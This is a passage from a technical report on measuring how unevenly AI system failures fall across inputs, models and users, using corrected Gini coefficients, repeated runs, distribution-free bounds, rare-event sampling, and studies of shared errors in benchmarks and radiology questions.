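When failures are very rare, the correction also understates real concentration. Suppose half the units have no risk and the other half have twice the average, so the true Gini coefficient is 0.5. With an average of 0.1 failures per unit, the ordinary coefficient is 0.917, close to the 0.909 that equal risks would produce, and the generalized coefficient is only 0.17.

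Simulation gives a better baseline. Some criminologists randomly assigned the observed number of crimes to places 99 times and used the average Lorenz curve as the reference. Bernasco and Steenbeek preferred their own formula because it is easier to apply, but the simulation also works when λ is 1 or more.

Another common shortcut is to drop the units with no failures. Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, compares this to declaring South Africa equal after looking only at its richest 10%. Dropping these units also doesn't remove the effect of chance. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini coefficient estimator for zero-truncated Poisson distributions*, derive the Gini coefficient among the remaining units when every unit has the same risk. It is about 0.05 when units average λ = 0.1 failures before any are dropped, and 0.25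 when λ = 1.

### Estimating the underlying rates

Another approach estimates how the rates vary between units and calculates the Gini coefficient of the rates instead of the counts. In *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues assume that each place has its own constant crime rate and that these rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers. The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean count. The first term is Poisson noise, and the second comes from real differences between places, which are larger when k is smaller.

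Mohler and colleagues fit k by maximum likelihood, but a rough estimate needs only the mean and the variance s² of the counts: k = μ²/(s² − μ). The Gini coefficient of the rates depends on k alone:

G = Γ(2k + 1) / [4^k Γ(k + 1)²]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The formula gives 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.88 for k = 0.1.

They tested the method on 8,911 homicides in Chicago from 2001 to 2017, using a grid of 6,524 cells. In a single year, the most violent cells appeared to account for about 35% of homicides. Over the full 17 years their share was about 15%, and the Poisson-gamma method gave roughly the same figure from a single year. The generalized Gini coefficient for single years was about half the correct value. In a simulation with rates like Chicago's, the ordinary Gini coefficient reached the correct value only with more than 20,000 homicides.

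Prieto Curiel and Bishop (2016), in *A measure of the concentration of rare events*, replace the gamma distribution with a small number of groups. Group i contains a share qᵢ of the units, all with the same rate λᵢ, and a statistical package chooses the number of groups that best fits the counts. Their rare event concentration coefficient (RECC) is the Gini coefficient of these rates:

RECC = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ qⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ| / (2 Σᵢ qᵢ λᵢ)

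Their main example is a 1993 survey of burglaries in 39,849 Dutch households, 91.9% of which had none. The ordinary Gini coefficient was 0.936, but it would have been about 0.90 even if every household had faced the same risk. The best-fitting model divided the households into five groups, ranging from 58% with a burglary rate of zero to about 3 in 10,000 with a rate of nearly eight a year. This model gave an RECC of 0.764. If the 17 households with six or more burglaries had had none, the RECC would have fallen to 0.709, while the ordinary coefficient would have fallen by only 0.001.

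The result depends on the statistical model. The rough Poisson-gamma estimate for the same burglary counts is about 0.84 instead of 0.76. One year of data isn't enough to tell which is closer to the true value, because a household with no burglaries that year may have a rate of zero or a rate of one every nine years.

Prieto Curiel compared the measures on 10,000 simulated populations in which everyone had the same risk. As crime became rarer, the ordinary Gini coefficient rose and the generalized one fell. The Poisson-gamma estimate was close to zero at higher crime rates but unstable at low ones. The RECC stayed closest to zero throughout. This is useful evidence that the RECC avoids false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the RECC detects real concentration, because none of the simulated populations had any.

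Mohler and colleagues tested the methods on Chicago homicides, where the concentration is real. They drew random samples of homicides and estimated the share in the most violent cells, treating the share in the full data as the truth. With samples of 500 homicides, the average error was 120% for the raw share, 11% for the method with groups and 9% for the Poisson-gamma method. With samples of 400, the method with groups did better than the Poisson-gamma method. Both methods are clearly preferable to the raw counts.

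Both methods assume that one event doesn't cause another. Mohler and colleagues simulated crimes that each triggered an average of 0.7 more soon afterwards. From 2,500 events, the Poisson-gamma method gave a Gini coefficient of 0.84, although the true value for the background rates was 0.54. Removing the events that were probably triggered by others reduced the estimate to 0.64. Logs from deployed AI systems could have the same problem, for example if a user who gets a bad answer sends the same request five more times.

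### Running each input several times

An AI evaluator has an advantage over a criminologist, because a tester can run the same input again under the same conditions. The runs that fail together are especially informative. With N inputs and R runs of each, the expected number of pairs of failed runs on the same input is

N × R(R − 1)/2 × (mean of the squared failure probabilities)

With 1,000 inputs and two runs of each, the expected number of pairs of failures on the same input is 0.1 for the even system and 10 for the concentrated one, so a second run tells them apart. Milder concentration takes many more runs to detect. Suppose half the inputs never fail and the other half fail 2% of the time. With three runs of each input, the expected number of pairs is 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the even system, and no test could reliably separate the two. With 20 runs, the expected numbers are 38 and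 19, which is usually a clear difference.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the same information to subtract the noise between runs. If p̂ is an input's observed failure rate over R runs, then

variance of true rates = variance of p̂ − (1/R) × mean of [R/(R − 1)] p̂(1 − p̂)

One study ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 13.3% of its runs under the more detailed of two prompts. Its observed failure rates varied across problems with a variance of about 0.085. Noise accounted for only 0.008 of that, leaving 0.077 for real differences between problems.

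To turn this variance into a Gini coefficient, a tester needs the shape of the distribution. A common choice for probabilities is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. If μ is the mean failure rate and σ² the corrected variance, then a + b = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1 and a = μ(a + b). The Gini coefficient is

G = 2B(2a, 2b) / [a B(a, b)²]

where B is the beta function. For Gemini 3.1 Pro this gives about 0.83, close to the ceiling of 0.87 for its failure rate. If every problem had been equally hard, five runs would have produced a measured coefficient of about 0.58 by chance. Most of the concentration on these problems is therefore real.

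A beta distribution can fit the average well and still predict poorly. Zhou and colleagues fitted one to half of the problems and used it to predict what share of the other half a model would pass on all five runs. The average error was 7.9 percentage points, no better than the 7.7 points from assuming the second half would look like the first. They attribute most of this error to the small number of problems in each half.

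A tester can also fit a and b directly to the number of failures per input by maximum likelihood, using the beta-binomial model. This is the counterpart of the Poisson-gamma model when the number of runs is fixed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it with a different number of runs for each question. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a version on 1,400 questions and checks it on 1,387 others. Both papers predict how often a language model succeeds at least once in several attempts, but a tester can also calculate a Gini coefficient from the fitted distribution.

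The model can also improve the estimates for individual inputs. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one beta distribution to a model's results on 57 problems and updates it for each problem. Applied to failures, this update gives an input with u failures in m runs an estimated failure probability of (a + u)/(a + b + m). If a is 0.1 and b is 9.9, an input that fails once in ten runs gets an estimate of 5.5% instead of 10%, and one that never fails gets 0.5% instead of 0. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the same kind of update to calculate how many prompts are likely to have a rate above a chosen threshold.

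These individual estimates pull every input's failure rate towards the average, so a Gini coefficient calculated from them is too low, while one calculated from the raw rates is too high. The coefficient of the fitted distribution avoids both errors if the model is right.

### Ranking on half the runs

A simple check needs no model of the failure probabilities. The tester splits the runs of each input into two halves, picks the worst inputs using the first half, and measures their share of the failures in the second. Inputs that were merely unlucky in the first half will fail at the ordinary rate in the second. (The same selection of unlucky cases makes the lowest accuracy among many small groups look too low, which matters for worst-group accuracy.)

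With 100 runs per input, the worst 5% of the even system's inputs have about 17% of its failures if the tester ranks inputs and counts failures on the same runs. If the tester ranks on half of the runs and counts on the other half, that share falls to the correct value, about 5%. The concentrated system's share is still 100% with this split.

The split check tends to underestimate concentration, while the raw share overestimates it. A set of inputs picked using the first half can account for, on average, at most as large a share of failures as the truly worst set. If the ranking is noisy, the tester will miss some of the worst inputs and the measured share will be too low. System A from the previous section, which fails half the time on 1% of its inputs and 1% of the time on the rest, shows how large this error can be.

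| Share of system A's failures on its worst 1% of inputs | 2 runs per input | 10 runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked and measured on the same runs | 42% | 34% |
| Ranked on one half, measured on the other | 12% | 27% |
| True share | 34% | 34% |

Reporting both numbers gives a rough range for the true share. If they are far apart, the tester needs more runs per input before saying much about concentration. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results makes the split estimate less noisy without requiring more runs.

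### Bounds that hold for any model

Repeated runs reduce one source of uncertainty, but another remains because the tested inputs are only a sample. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that gives an upper bound on the Gini coefficient for all the inputs a system will receive. It works for any model and any distribution of losses, provided that the tested inputs are a random sample from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment.

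The method first sorts the n observed losses. For any continuous distribution, the true share of losses at or below each observed one behaves like a sorted list of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Statisticians know how much such a list is likely to vary, so they can set lower limits for every position that all hold at once with, say, 95% probability. Subtracting these limits from 1 and reversing their order gives upper limits. Both sets of limits remain valid for distributions with ties. Since either set can fail, a cautious user should split the total error probability equally between them.

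These limits form a band around the whole loss distribution. Turning the band on its side gives a lower curve Q_low and an upper curve Q_high for the quantile function Q(p). The quantile formula for the Gini coefficient is equivalent to 2∫ p Q(p) dp / ∫ Q(p) dp − 1, so putting the upper curve in the numerator and the lower one in the denominator gives

G ≤ 2∫ p Q_high(p) dp / ∫ Q_low(p) dp − 1

Whenever the band contains the true distribution, this bound holds. Losses need a known maximum, because otherwise Q_high is infinite beyond the largest observed loss. (Losses with infinite variance cause separate problems for estimating the Gini coefficient.)

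In one experiment, Deng and colleagues chose among 50 versions of a toxic-comment detector, each rescaling its confidence differently. The loss was the squared gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. They used 100 comments from each of four groups defined by race and gender, and wanted a low average loss and a small difference between the groups' median losses. A simple band gave a bound of 0.91 on the largest difference in medians. The more refined Berk–Jones band gave 0.075, and a band they optimized for this purpose gave 0.016. On a large separate test set, the difference was 0.00004. The bound on the average loss was 0.33, and the measured average was 0.20.

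In another experiment, Deng and colleagues used the Gini coefficient on a model that identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell has received. Using 2,500 images, they picked one of 50 decision thresholds by minimizing the bound on the average loss plus 0.2 times the bound on the Gini coefficient. This threshold spread losses more evenly than the one picked by minimizing the bound on the average loss alone.

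For rare pass/fail failures, however, the Gini bound is nearly useless. Suppose 10% of 2,500 inputs fail. A simple 95% band puts the true failure rate between about 7.3% and 12.7%. The formula uses the higher rate in the numerator and the lower one in the denominator, which gives a bound of 2.27, although a Gini coefficient can never exceed 1. To get a bound below 1, the tester would have to know the failure rate to within about 0.26 percentage points, less than half its standard error in a sample of this size. Bounding the failure rate f directly and using G = 1 − f works better, giving a Gini coefficient of at most 0.93.

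The bound also applies to the measured losses, which include noise between runs. It still holds for the underlying failure probabilities if each input's loss is its average over several runs, because noise can only raise the expected Gini coefficient in a large population. But it can't show that failures are truly concentrated, since the upper bound can be high even when all inputs have equal risk.

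*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) adapts this kind of guarantee to language models. A developer supplies several candidate prompts, a measure such as the average loss or the Gini coefficient, and a limit, and the method returns the prompts whose upper bound on that measure is below the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also gives guarantees that hold for any distribution, but for average loss instead of the Gini coefficient. It tightens its bounds by using the variance of the losses as well as their range. This should help most when failures are rare. At a 1% failure rate, pass/fail losses have a range of 1 but a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

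## How unevenly failures fall across prompts, for one model and for many

Measuring how one model's failures fall across prompts is easiest when a computer can write the prompts and check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned nine problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 variants of each problem. The researchers ran three small models on the variants, 16 to 40 times each: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

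For each variant, the researchers drew K of the stored answers at random and took the most common one. They counted a failure if that answer was wrong or if there was a tie. In three pairings of a model with a template, a single value in a single blank accounted for more than 80% of all failures.

| Model | Value that caused most failures | Share of variants with that value | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
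| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the golf or tennis balls are blue | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | a fruit field of 35 hectares or square yards | 11% | 81% |

The shares of variants follow from the number of values each blank can take, which are 15, 31 and 9.

When the ratio contained one cup of water, the Qwen model often converted cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In one example, gpt-oss-20b calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 35 × 43 wrong. Changing the person's name or the drink made little difference to the failure rate.

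To measure concentration, Kim and colleagues used the total variation distance between the failures and an even spread. If a blank can take m values and pⱼ is the share of failures at value j, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |pⱼ − 1/m|

This distance is the share of failures that would have to move to other values to make the spread even. It equals the largest vertical gap between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, with the blank's values as the units. For the size of the fruit field, 81% of failures fell on one of nine values. If no other value had more than its even share of 0.11, the distance was 0.81 − 0.11, or 0.70.

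The researchers calculated the distance for every blank in 17 model-template pairs. The largest distance in each pair ranged from 0.21 to 0.98, with a median of 0.87, so strong concentration was common but not universal. The two lowest values came from a long problem about popcorn, on which the Qwen model failed 4.5% of variants and the Gemini model 2.6%. On most of the other problems, the models failed less than 1% of variants.

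Chance inflates these distances when failures are few, as it does the Gini coefficient. With the largest vote, the Qwen model failed only about 20 variants of the sugar problem. If 20 failures were scattered at random over a blank with 50 possible values, the distance would be about 0.67. But chance can't explain why 86% of failures in the table fall on one value, since an even spread would put only 7% there.

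Looking at one blank at a time can also understate how narrow a problem is. With the largest vote, the Gemini model's distances on the fruit problem reached the highest possible value for two blanks: 0.889 for the size of the field, which has nine values, and 0.983 for the number of fruits per unit of area, which has 60. Nearly all the remaining failures therefore shared one value in each blank, presumably 35 and 43. Only one variant in 540 contains both numbers. Since the average failure rate was 0.095%, the model must have failed about half the time on those variants and almost never on the rest, a pattern very close to that of the concentrated system at the start of this report.

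### Why voting concentrates failures

Majority voting removes scattered failures but keeps persistent ones. Suppose a model answers one variant wrongly on 10% of runs and another on 60%, and gives the same wrong answer to a variant whenever it is wrong. A majority vote among 15 answers is wrong about 0.003% of the time on the first variant and 79% of the time on the second. Voting therefore increases the ratio between the two failure rates from six to more than 20,000.

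The same thing happened in the experiment on the problem about blue balls. Voting over 16 answers instead of 4 cut the Qwen model's failure rate from 0.23% to 0.11%, while the largest distance rose from 0.68 to 0.80. But voting barely changed the distance on the popcorn problem.

The study therefore describes models combined with a voting procedure that few users apply. A single answer from the same model fails more often and less predictably. Kim and colleagues say their method may work less well without voting.

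### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

When failures are concentrated, testers can estimate a low failure rate with fewer runs. A tester who draws prompts uniformly needs about 10 million runs, nearly all of them successes, to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. If most failures share a few values, the tester can draw those values more often and correct the estimate for the oversampling.

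Kim and colleagues find the values with the cross-entropy method, a technique for estimating the probability of rare events that Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of variants, at first uniformly, and run the model on them.
2. Keep only the variants that failed. For each blank, calculate how often each value occurs among them, giving less weight to variants that the current procedure draws more often than uniform sampling would.
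3. Move the probability of drawing each value a tenth of the way towards that frequency.
4. Repeat ten times, then mix the result with uniform sampling so that every variant keeps some chance of selection.

The failure rate is then a weighted average:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(Z) × P(Z)/Q(Z)

Here N is the number of variants drawn, and f(Z) is 1 if variant Z fails and 0 otherwise. P(Z) is the probability of drawing Z under uniform sampling, and Q(Z) is the probability of drawing it under the learned procedure. If the procedure draws a variant 50 times as often as uniform sampling would, a failure on it counts as 1/50 of a failure. The final mixing step protects against failures that the method has not discovered. If 10% of the draws are uniform, no failure can count as more than 10 failures.

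The largest saving was a factor of 156, for the Gemini model on the fruit problem with votes of 16. With votes of 4, the saving on the same problem was only 1.06. Across the 17 pairings, with the largest votes and 10% uniform draws, the median saving was about 4.6 and the second largest was 17. The fruit problem suits the method unusually well because the method adjusts each blank separately, and failures on that problem occurred only when each of two blanks had one particular value. The method would probably do worse if failures depended on a relationship between blanks, such as two numbers being equal.

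These estimates can distinguish models that look identical on an ordinary test. On a problem about the length of a fish, with votes of 16, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time, the Gemini model 0.033% and the Qwen model 0.061%, so all three were more than 99.9% accurate. A developer can also use the learned probabilities to see which values to repair.

Kim and colleagues excluded nine of the 27 pairings because the model had no failures in about 100,000 variants with votes of 8. They expect that a larger budget might reveal similar patterns in these pairings, but they have no evidence for it. The study therefore doesn't show how concentrated failures are in the pairings with the lowest failure rates. The models are also small, and a uniform draw from a template is very different from the mix of requests that a deployed system receives.

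### Reruns and variants of simple prompts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an arrow. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains an original prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt.

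The five best models passed 96% to 98% of single runs. On average, they would pass all 16 runs in a family (four on each of its four prompts) an estimated 85.8% of the time.

Multiplying many chances together lowers any score, so a drop like this is not evidence that failures are concentrated. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of success on every run, it would pass all 16 runs in 70% of families. It actually passed all 16 in 92.4%, because its failures recur on the same few prompts. For a given average failure rate, more concentrated failures give a higher family score.

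| Model and reasoning effort | Passes one run | Passes at least one of four | Passes all four | Passes all 16 in a family | Chance that a failed run would be followed by three more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | about 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 68% |
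| GPT-6 Luna, highest | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 58% |

The last column is the probability of failing four runs in a row divided by the probability of failing one. This ratio would be close to zero for the even system and 100% for the concentrated one.

In the two rows for GPT-6.2 Astra, more reasoning had much the same effect as voting. It cut the failure rate from 5.1% to 2.2%, but the share of prompts that the model failed four times in a row stayed at 2.1%, so nearly all the failures it removed were scattered ones. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts with mixed results.

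Failures clustered much less within families of four prompts than on single prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least one of four runs on about 2.5% of prompts, and 7.6% of families contained at least one of these prompts. That share would have been 2.5% if the failing prompts had filled whole families, and 10% if each had been in a different family. For each of the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one failing prompt, and the model solved the other three in every run.

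A developer who finds one failing prompt therefore can't assume that close variants fail too. This fits the arithmetic results, where a model could multiply most numbers correctly but not 35 by 43. In both studies the triggers for failure seem narrow, so each is easy to repair but hard to find by testing similar prompts.

Refusals were even more concentrated. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of runs (about 53), all in six of the 136 families. If the refusals had been spread evenly over all runs, they would have affected about 23% of families in a test with 16 runs per family. Instead, they lowered the family score by 4.4 percentage points.

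Failures are less concentrated in particular types of task than they first appear. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception, but 58% of all the prompts include an image.

How the researchers selected prompts limits what the benchmark shows about ordinary use. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. This removed most of the prompts that every model handles well. A random sample of everyday requests would include many of those, so the average failure rate would be lower and the failures would probably fall on a smaller share of the prompts. The filter may also have weakened the clustering within families, because it discarded variants that all the models solved. However, 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts,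 so the prompts were not chosen for those models' failures.

### Problems that a model almost never solves

Some failures persist over far more than 16 runs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated attempts by the Pythia models, an older family of language models, at 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They wanted to explain a puzzle about retrying. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that k attempts all fail is

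(1 − p)ᵏ

This shrinks exponentially as k grows. But averaged over all the problems, the share left unsolved shrank much more slowly, roughly following a power law, k⁻ᵇ for some constant b.

The explanation lies in how the success rates vary between problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, and, under mild conditions, only then. In other words, there must be enough problems that the model can solve but almost never does. (They call this distribution heavy-tailed, but its tail consists of very small success rates, not of very large losses.)

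Suppose a model solves 10% of problems on the first attempt. If every problem has the same 10% success rate, only about 0.003% remain unsolved after 100 attempts. If the success rates are instead spread uniformly between 0 and 20%, about 5% remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 0.5% after 1,000. In this second case, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share only tenfold, which is a power law with b = 1.

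Retrying also changes which problems account for the failures. In the uniform example, the hardest tenth of the problems accounts for about 11% of the failures on the first attempt, barely more than an even share. After 100 attempts, that same tenth accounts for 87% of the problems still unsolved. Results from a single attempt can therefore be very misleading about how concentrated failures are in a system that uses retries, voting or extra reasoning.

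The measured success rates fitted this account well. Many were near zero, and the maximum was often only about 1% or 10%, which shows how weak the Pythia models are at mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest caution about generalizing, because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty and researchers are more likely to write about a data set that shows a neat power law. A strong model's success rates on everyday requests may be distributed differently. If a model has never solved a problem, its true success rate could be zero, or it could be too small to detect in the number of attempts made. This uncertainty matters for any forecast beyond the observed runs.

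### Do different models fail on the same prompts?

A model's failure on a prompt is a smaller problem if another model can handle that prompt. Suppose three companies each sell a system that always fails on a fixed 1% of inputs and never on the rest. If the systems fail on different inputs, a user who can switch between them always has one that works, but if they fail on the same inputs, switching never helps. Each system's average failure rate and Gini coefficient are the same in both cases.

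Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems in this way in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, using an existing audit that covered 11 data sets on recognizing facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of texts. Between 2020 and 2022, the audit recorded the answers of three systems for each data set, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

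Their baseline assumes that the systems fail independently, so the expected share of inputs on which all three fail is the product of their failure rates. For recognizing spoken digits, this is 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or about 2.7%, but the observed share was 12.9%. In all 11 data sets, inputs that all three systems failed and inputs that all three got right were both more common than the baseline predicted.

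| Data set | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Share of the best system's failures that the other two share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 59% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 32% |
| WAIMAI (takeaway reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 59% |
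| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 53% |

The ratio of the observed share to the expected share can be misleading. It is about 5 for DIGIT and 260 for FLUENT, but the difference is mostly because the expected share becomes tiny when all the failure rates are low. The last column is easier to compare between data sets. When the best system fails, the other two also fail roughly half the time, ranging from 13% to 67% across the 11 data sets.

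Independence is a deliberately neutral baseline. If some inputs are harder than others for every system, shared failures will exceed it even when the systems have nothing else in common. Toups and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with two kinds of input, hard and easy. To match the data, about a quarter of the inputs had to be hard, with failure rates about 3.5 times the average. Those inputs would account for about 88% of each system's failures. They consider these values extreme, but a single model's failures were far more concentrated on the arithmetic templates.

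Difficulty for humans explains only part of the pattern. For one set of faces, all three systems failed more often on images whose emotion human annotators disagreed about. But the systems also shared failures on some images that nearly all the annotators labeled alike. Shared training data or methods might explain the rest, although Toups and colleagues couldn't test this because the companies disclose so little about their systems. They also found that two dermatologists classifying images of skin lesions made the same errors more often than two AI models did, so shared failures don't prove that systems have a common design.

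Improvements to one system mostly helped with inputs that other systems already handled. On WAIMAI, Amazon's system classified about 300 more reviews correctly in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that the other two systems also failed, but made new errors on 78 others that they failed, so the number that all three failed didn't change. On average across the data sets, inputs that both other systems failed made up 27% of the possible improvements and 10% of the actual ones. The average failure rate can therefore fall without reducing the number of inputs that every system fails.

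Kelly and colleagues found shared failures among much newer models. In families where at least three of their 18 models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the 89 failed runs across the family's four prompts. The difference between 61% and 43% is moderate, and choosing prompts that earlier models had failed may have affected it. Still, a small change in wording or layout can apparently make models from several companies fail.

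### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, comparing their answers can reveal a problem only if the answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It used the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford University, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

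For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One possible reason is that some wrong options are more plausible than others, and stronger models rule out the implausible ones. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong in the key.

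This measure includes only questions that both models failed, so it doesn't show whether their failures fall on the same questions. Two models that shared only ten failures out of thousands could still score 100%. The measure does show that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right.

Mistakes that models share also affect how testers count failures. Many evaluations use one language model to grade another, and a grader that makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Such a test misses some shared failures, so it can make them look rarer and less concentrated than they are.

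The same study simulated employers that use language models to rank job applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so some of the rejections may not have been failures. Still, the result shows that using 20 different models can give applicants little protection against being rejected by every employer.

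### Dangerous errors in radiology questions

The studies so far count every wrong answer equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also records which wrong answers could hurt a patient. Its benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked an option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, a delay or serious mismanagement. The researchers tested 34 language models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

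With no reference material, the 34 models answered 73.5% of questions correctly on average and chose a high-risk wrong option, one that could cause harm, on 12.0%. These high-risk errors fell very unevenly across questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models made one. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option.

The counts add up to 374 high-risk errors on those 15 questions, out of about 816 in total, so 7.5% of the questions accounted for about 46% of the high-risk errors. If every model had had the same 12% chance of a high-risk error on every question, the 15 questions with the most errors would have had only about 15% of the total by chance. The highest possible share was about 63%, because each model can make at most one error per question.

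Part of this concentration may come from which options the radiologist labeled high-risk. A question with several high-risk options gives a model more ways to make a dangerous error than a question with one, and a question with none can't produce a dangerous error. The 46% also describes the models as a group, so a single model's errors could be more concentrated.

For eight of the models, taking the most common of up to 20 answers instead of a single answer lowered the average rate of high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%, which suggests that most of these errors were persistent. A model's confidence, measured by how consistently it chose the same option across repeated runs, was also a weak sign of error. On a scale from 0 to 100%, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

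Combining different models had similar limits. One group of three large models, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1, answered 14.5% of questions wrongly by majority vote. All three chose the same wrong option on 7.0% of all questions. Three models that each failed independently on 20% of questions would all be wrong on 0.8%. Wind and colleagues point out that unanimous errors overlap with the questions on which single models do worst, so a doctor would see the most agreement on questions where it is least trustworthy.

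Giving the models a short explanation written by a clinician helped much more, reducing high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6% and making the extreme questions less extreme. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote these explanations, so the result is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. Automatic searches of a radiology reference site reduced high-risk errors only to about 10%.

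The most severe errors fell on other questions. The radiologist also marked some options as unsafe, a stricter category for answers that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. Without reference material, the models chose unsafe options on 1.8% of questions, or roughly 120 times in total. None of those choices occurred on the 15 questions with the most high-risk errors, which accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. A hospital that fixed only those 15 questions would therefore not have removed any unsafe answers. The labels might explain this result if those questions had no unsafe options.

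## How unevenly failures fall across users

A heavy user of an AI system encounters more failures than a light user, even if the system serves both equally well. Suppose 1,000 people send 100,000 messages in a month, and the ten heaviest users send 30% of them. If every message has a 1% chance of failure, those ten people encounter about 300 of the 1,000 failures, an average of 30 each. The other 990 average 0.7 each, and about half of them encounter none. So 1% of the users encounter 30% of the failures only because they send 30% of the messages.

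### Correcting for exposure

To separate uneven use from uneven treatment, a tester can compare a user's share of the failures with the same user's share of the messages:

relative risk = share of failures / share of use

This equals the user's failure rate divided by the average failure rate. A value of 1 means the user's messages fail as often as the average message.

The Gini coefficient needs the same correction, and Brauer and Wüthrich's method for unequal exposure provides it. With two groups, the corrected coefficient is the worse-served group's share of failures minus its share of use. The table shows three ways the 1,000 failures could fall, assuming the users within each group are identical.

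| Heavy users' share of failures | Their failure rate | Everyone else's failure rate | Heavy users' relative risk | Gini over users | Gini corrected for exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 45% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the system serves heavy users better than everyone else, but their share of failures is still 20 times their share of users. The uncorrected coefficient is therefore misleading about which users the system serves badly.

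The uncorrected coefficient is still better for judging how much harm individual people experience, because someone who gets 30 bad answers a month is affected by all 30. A developer looking for a group that the system handles badly needs the corrected coefficient.

Corrected rates are very noisy for light users. Someone who sends two messages and encounters one failure has a relative risk of 50 in this example, which is probably bad luck. The methods for telling concentration from chance apply here too, with each user's expected number of failures proportional to their use.

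### Health advice by conversation and by user

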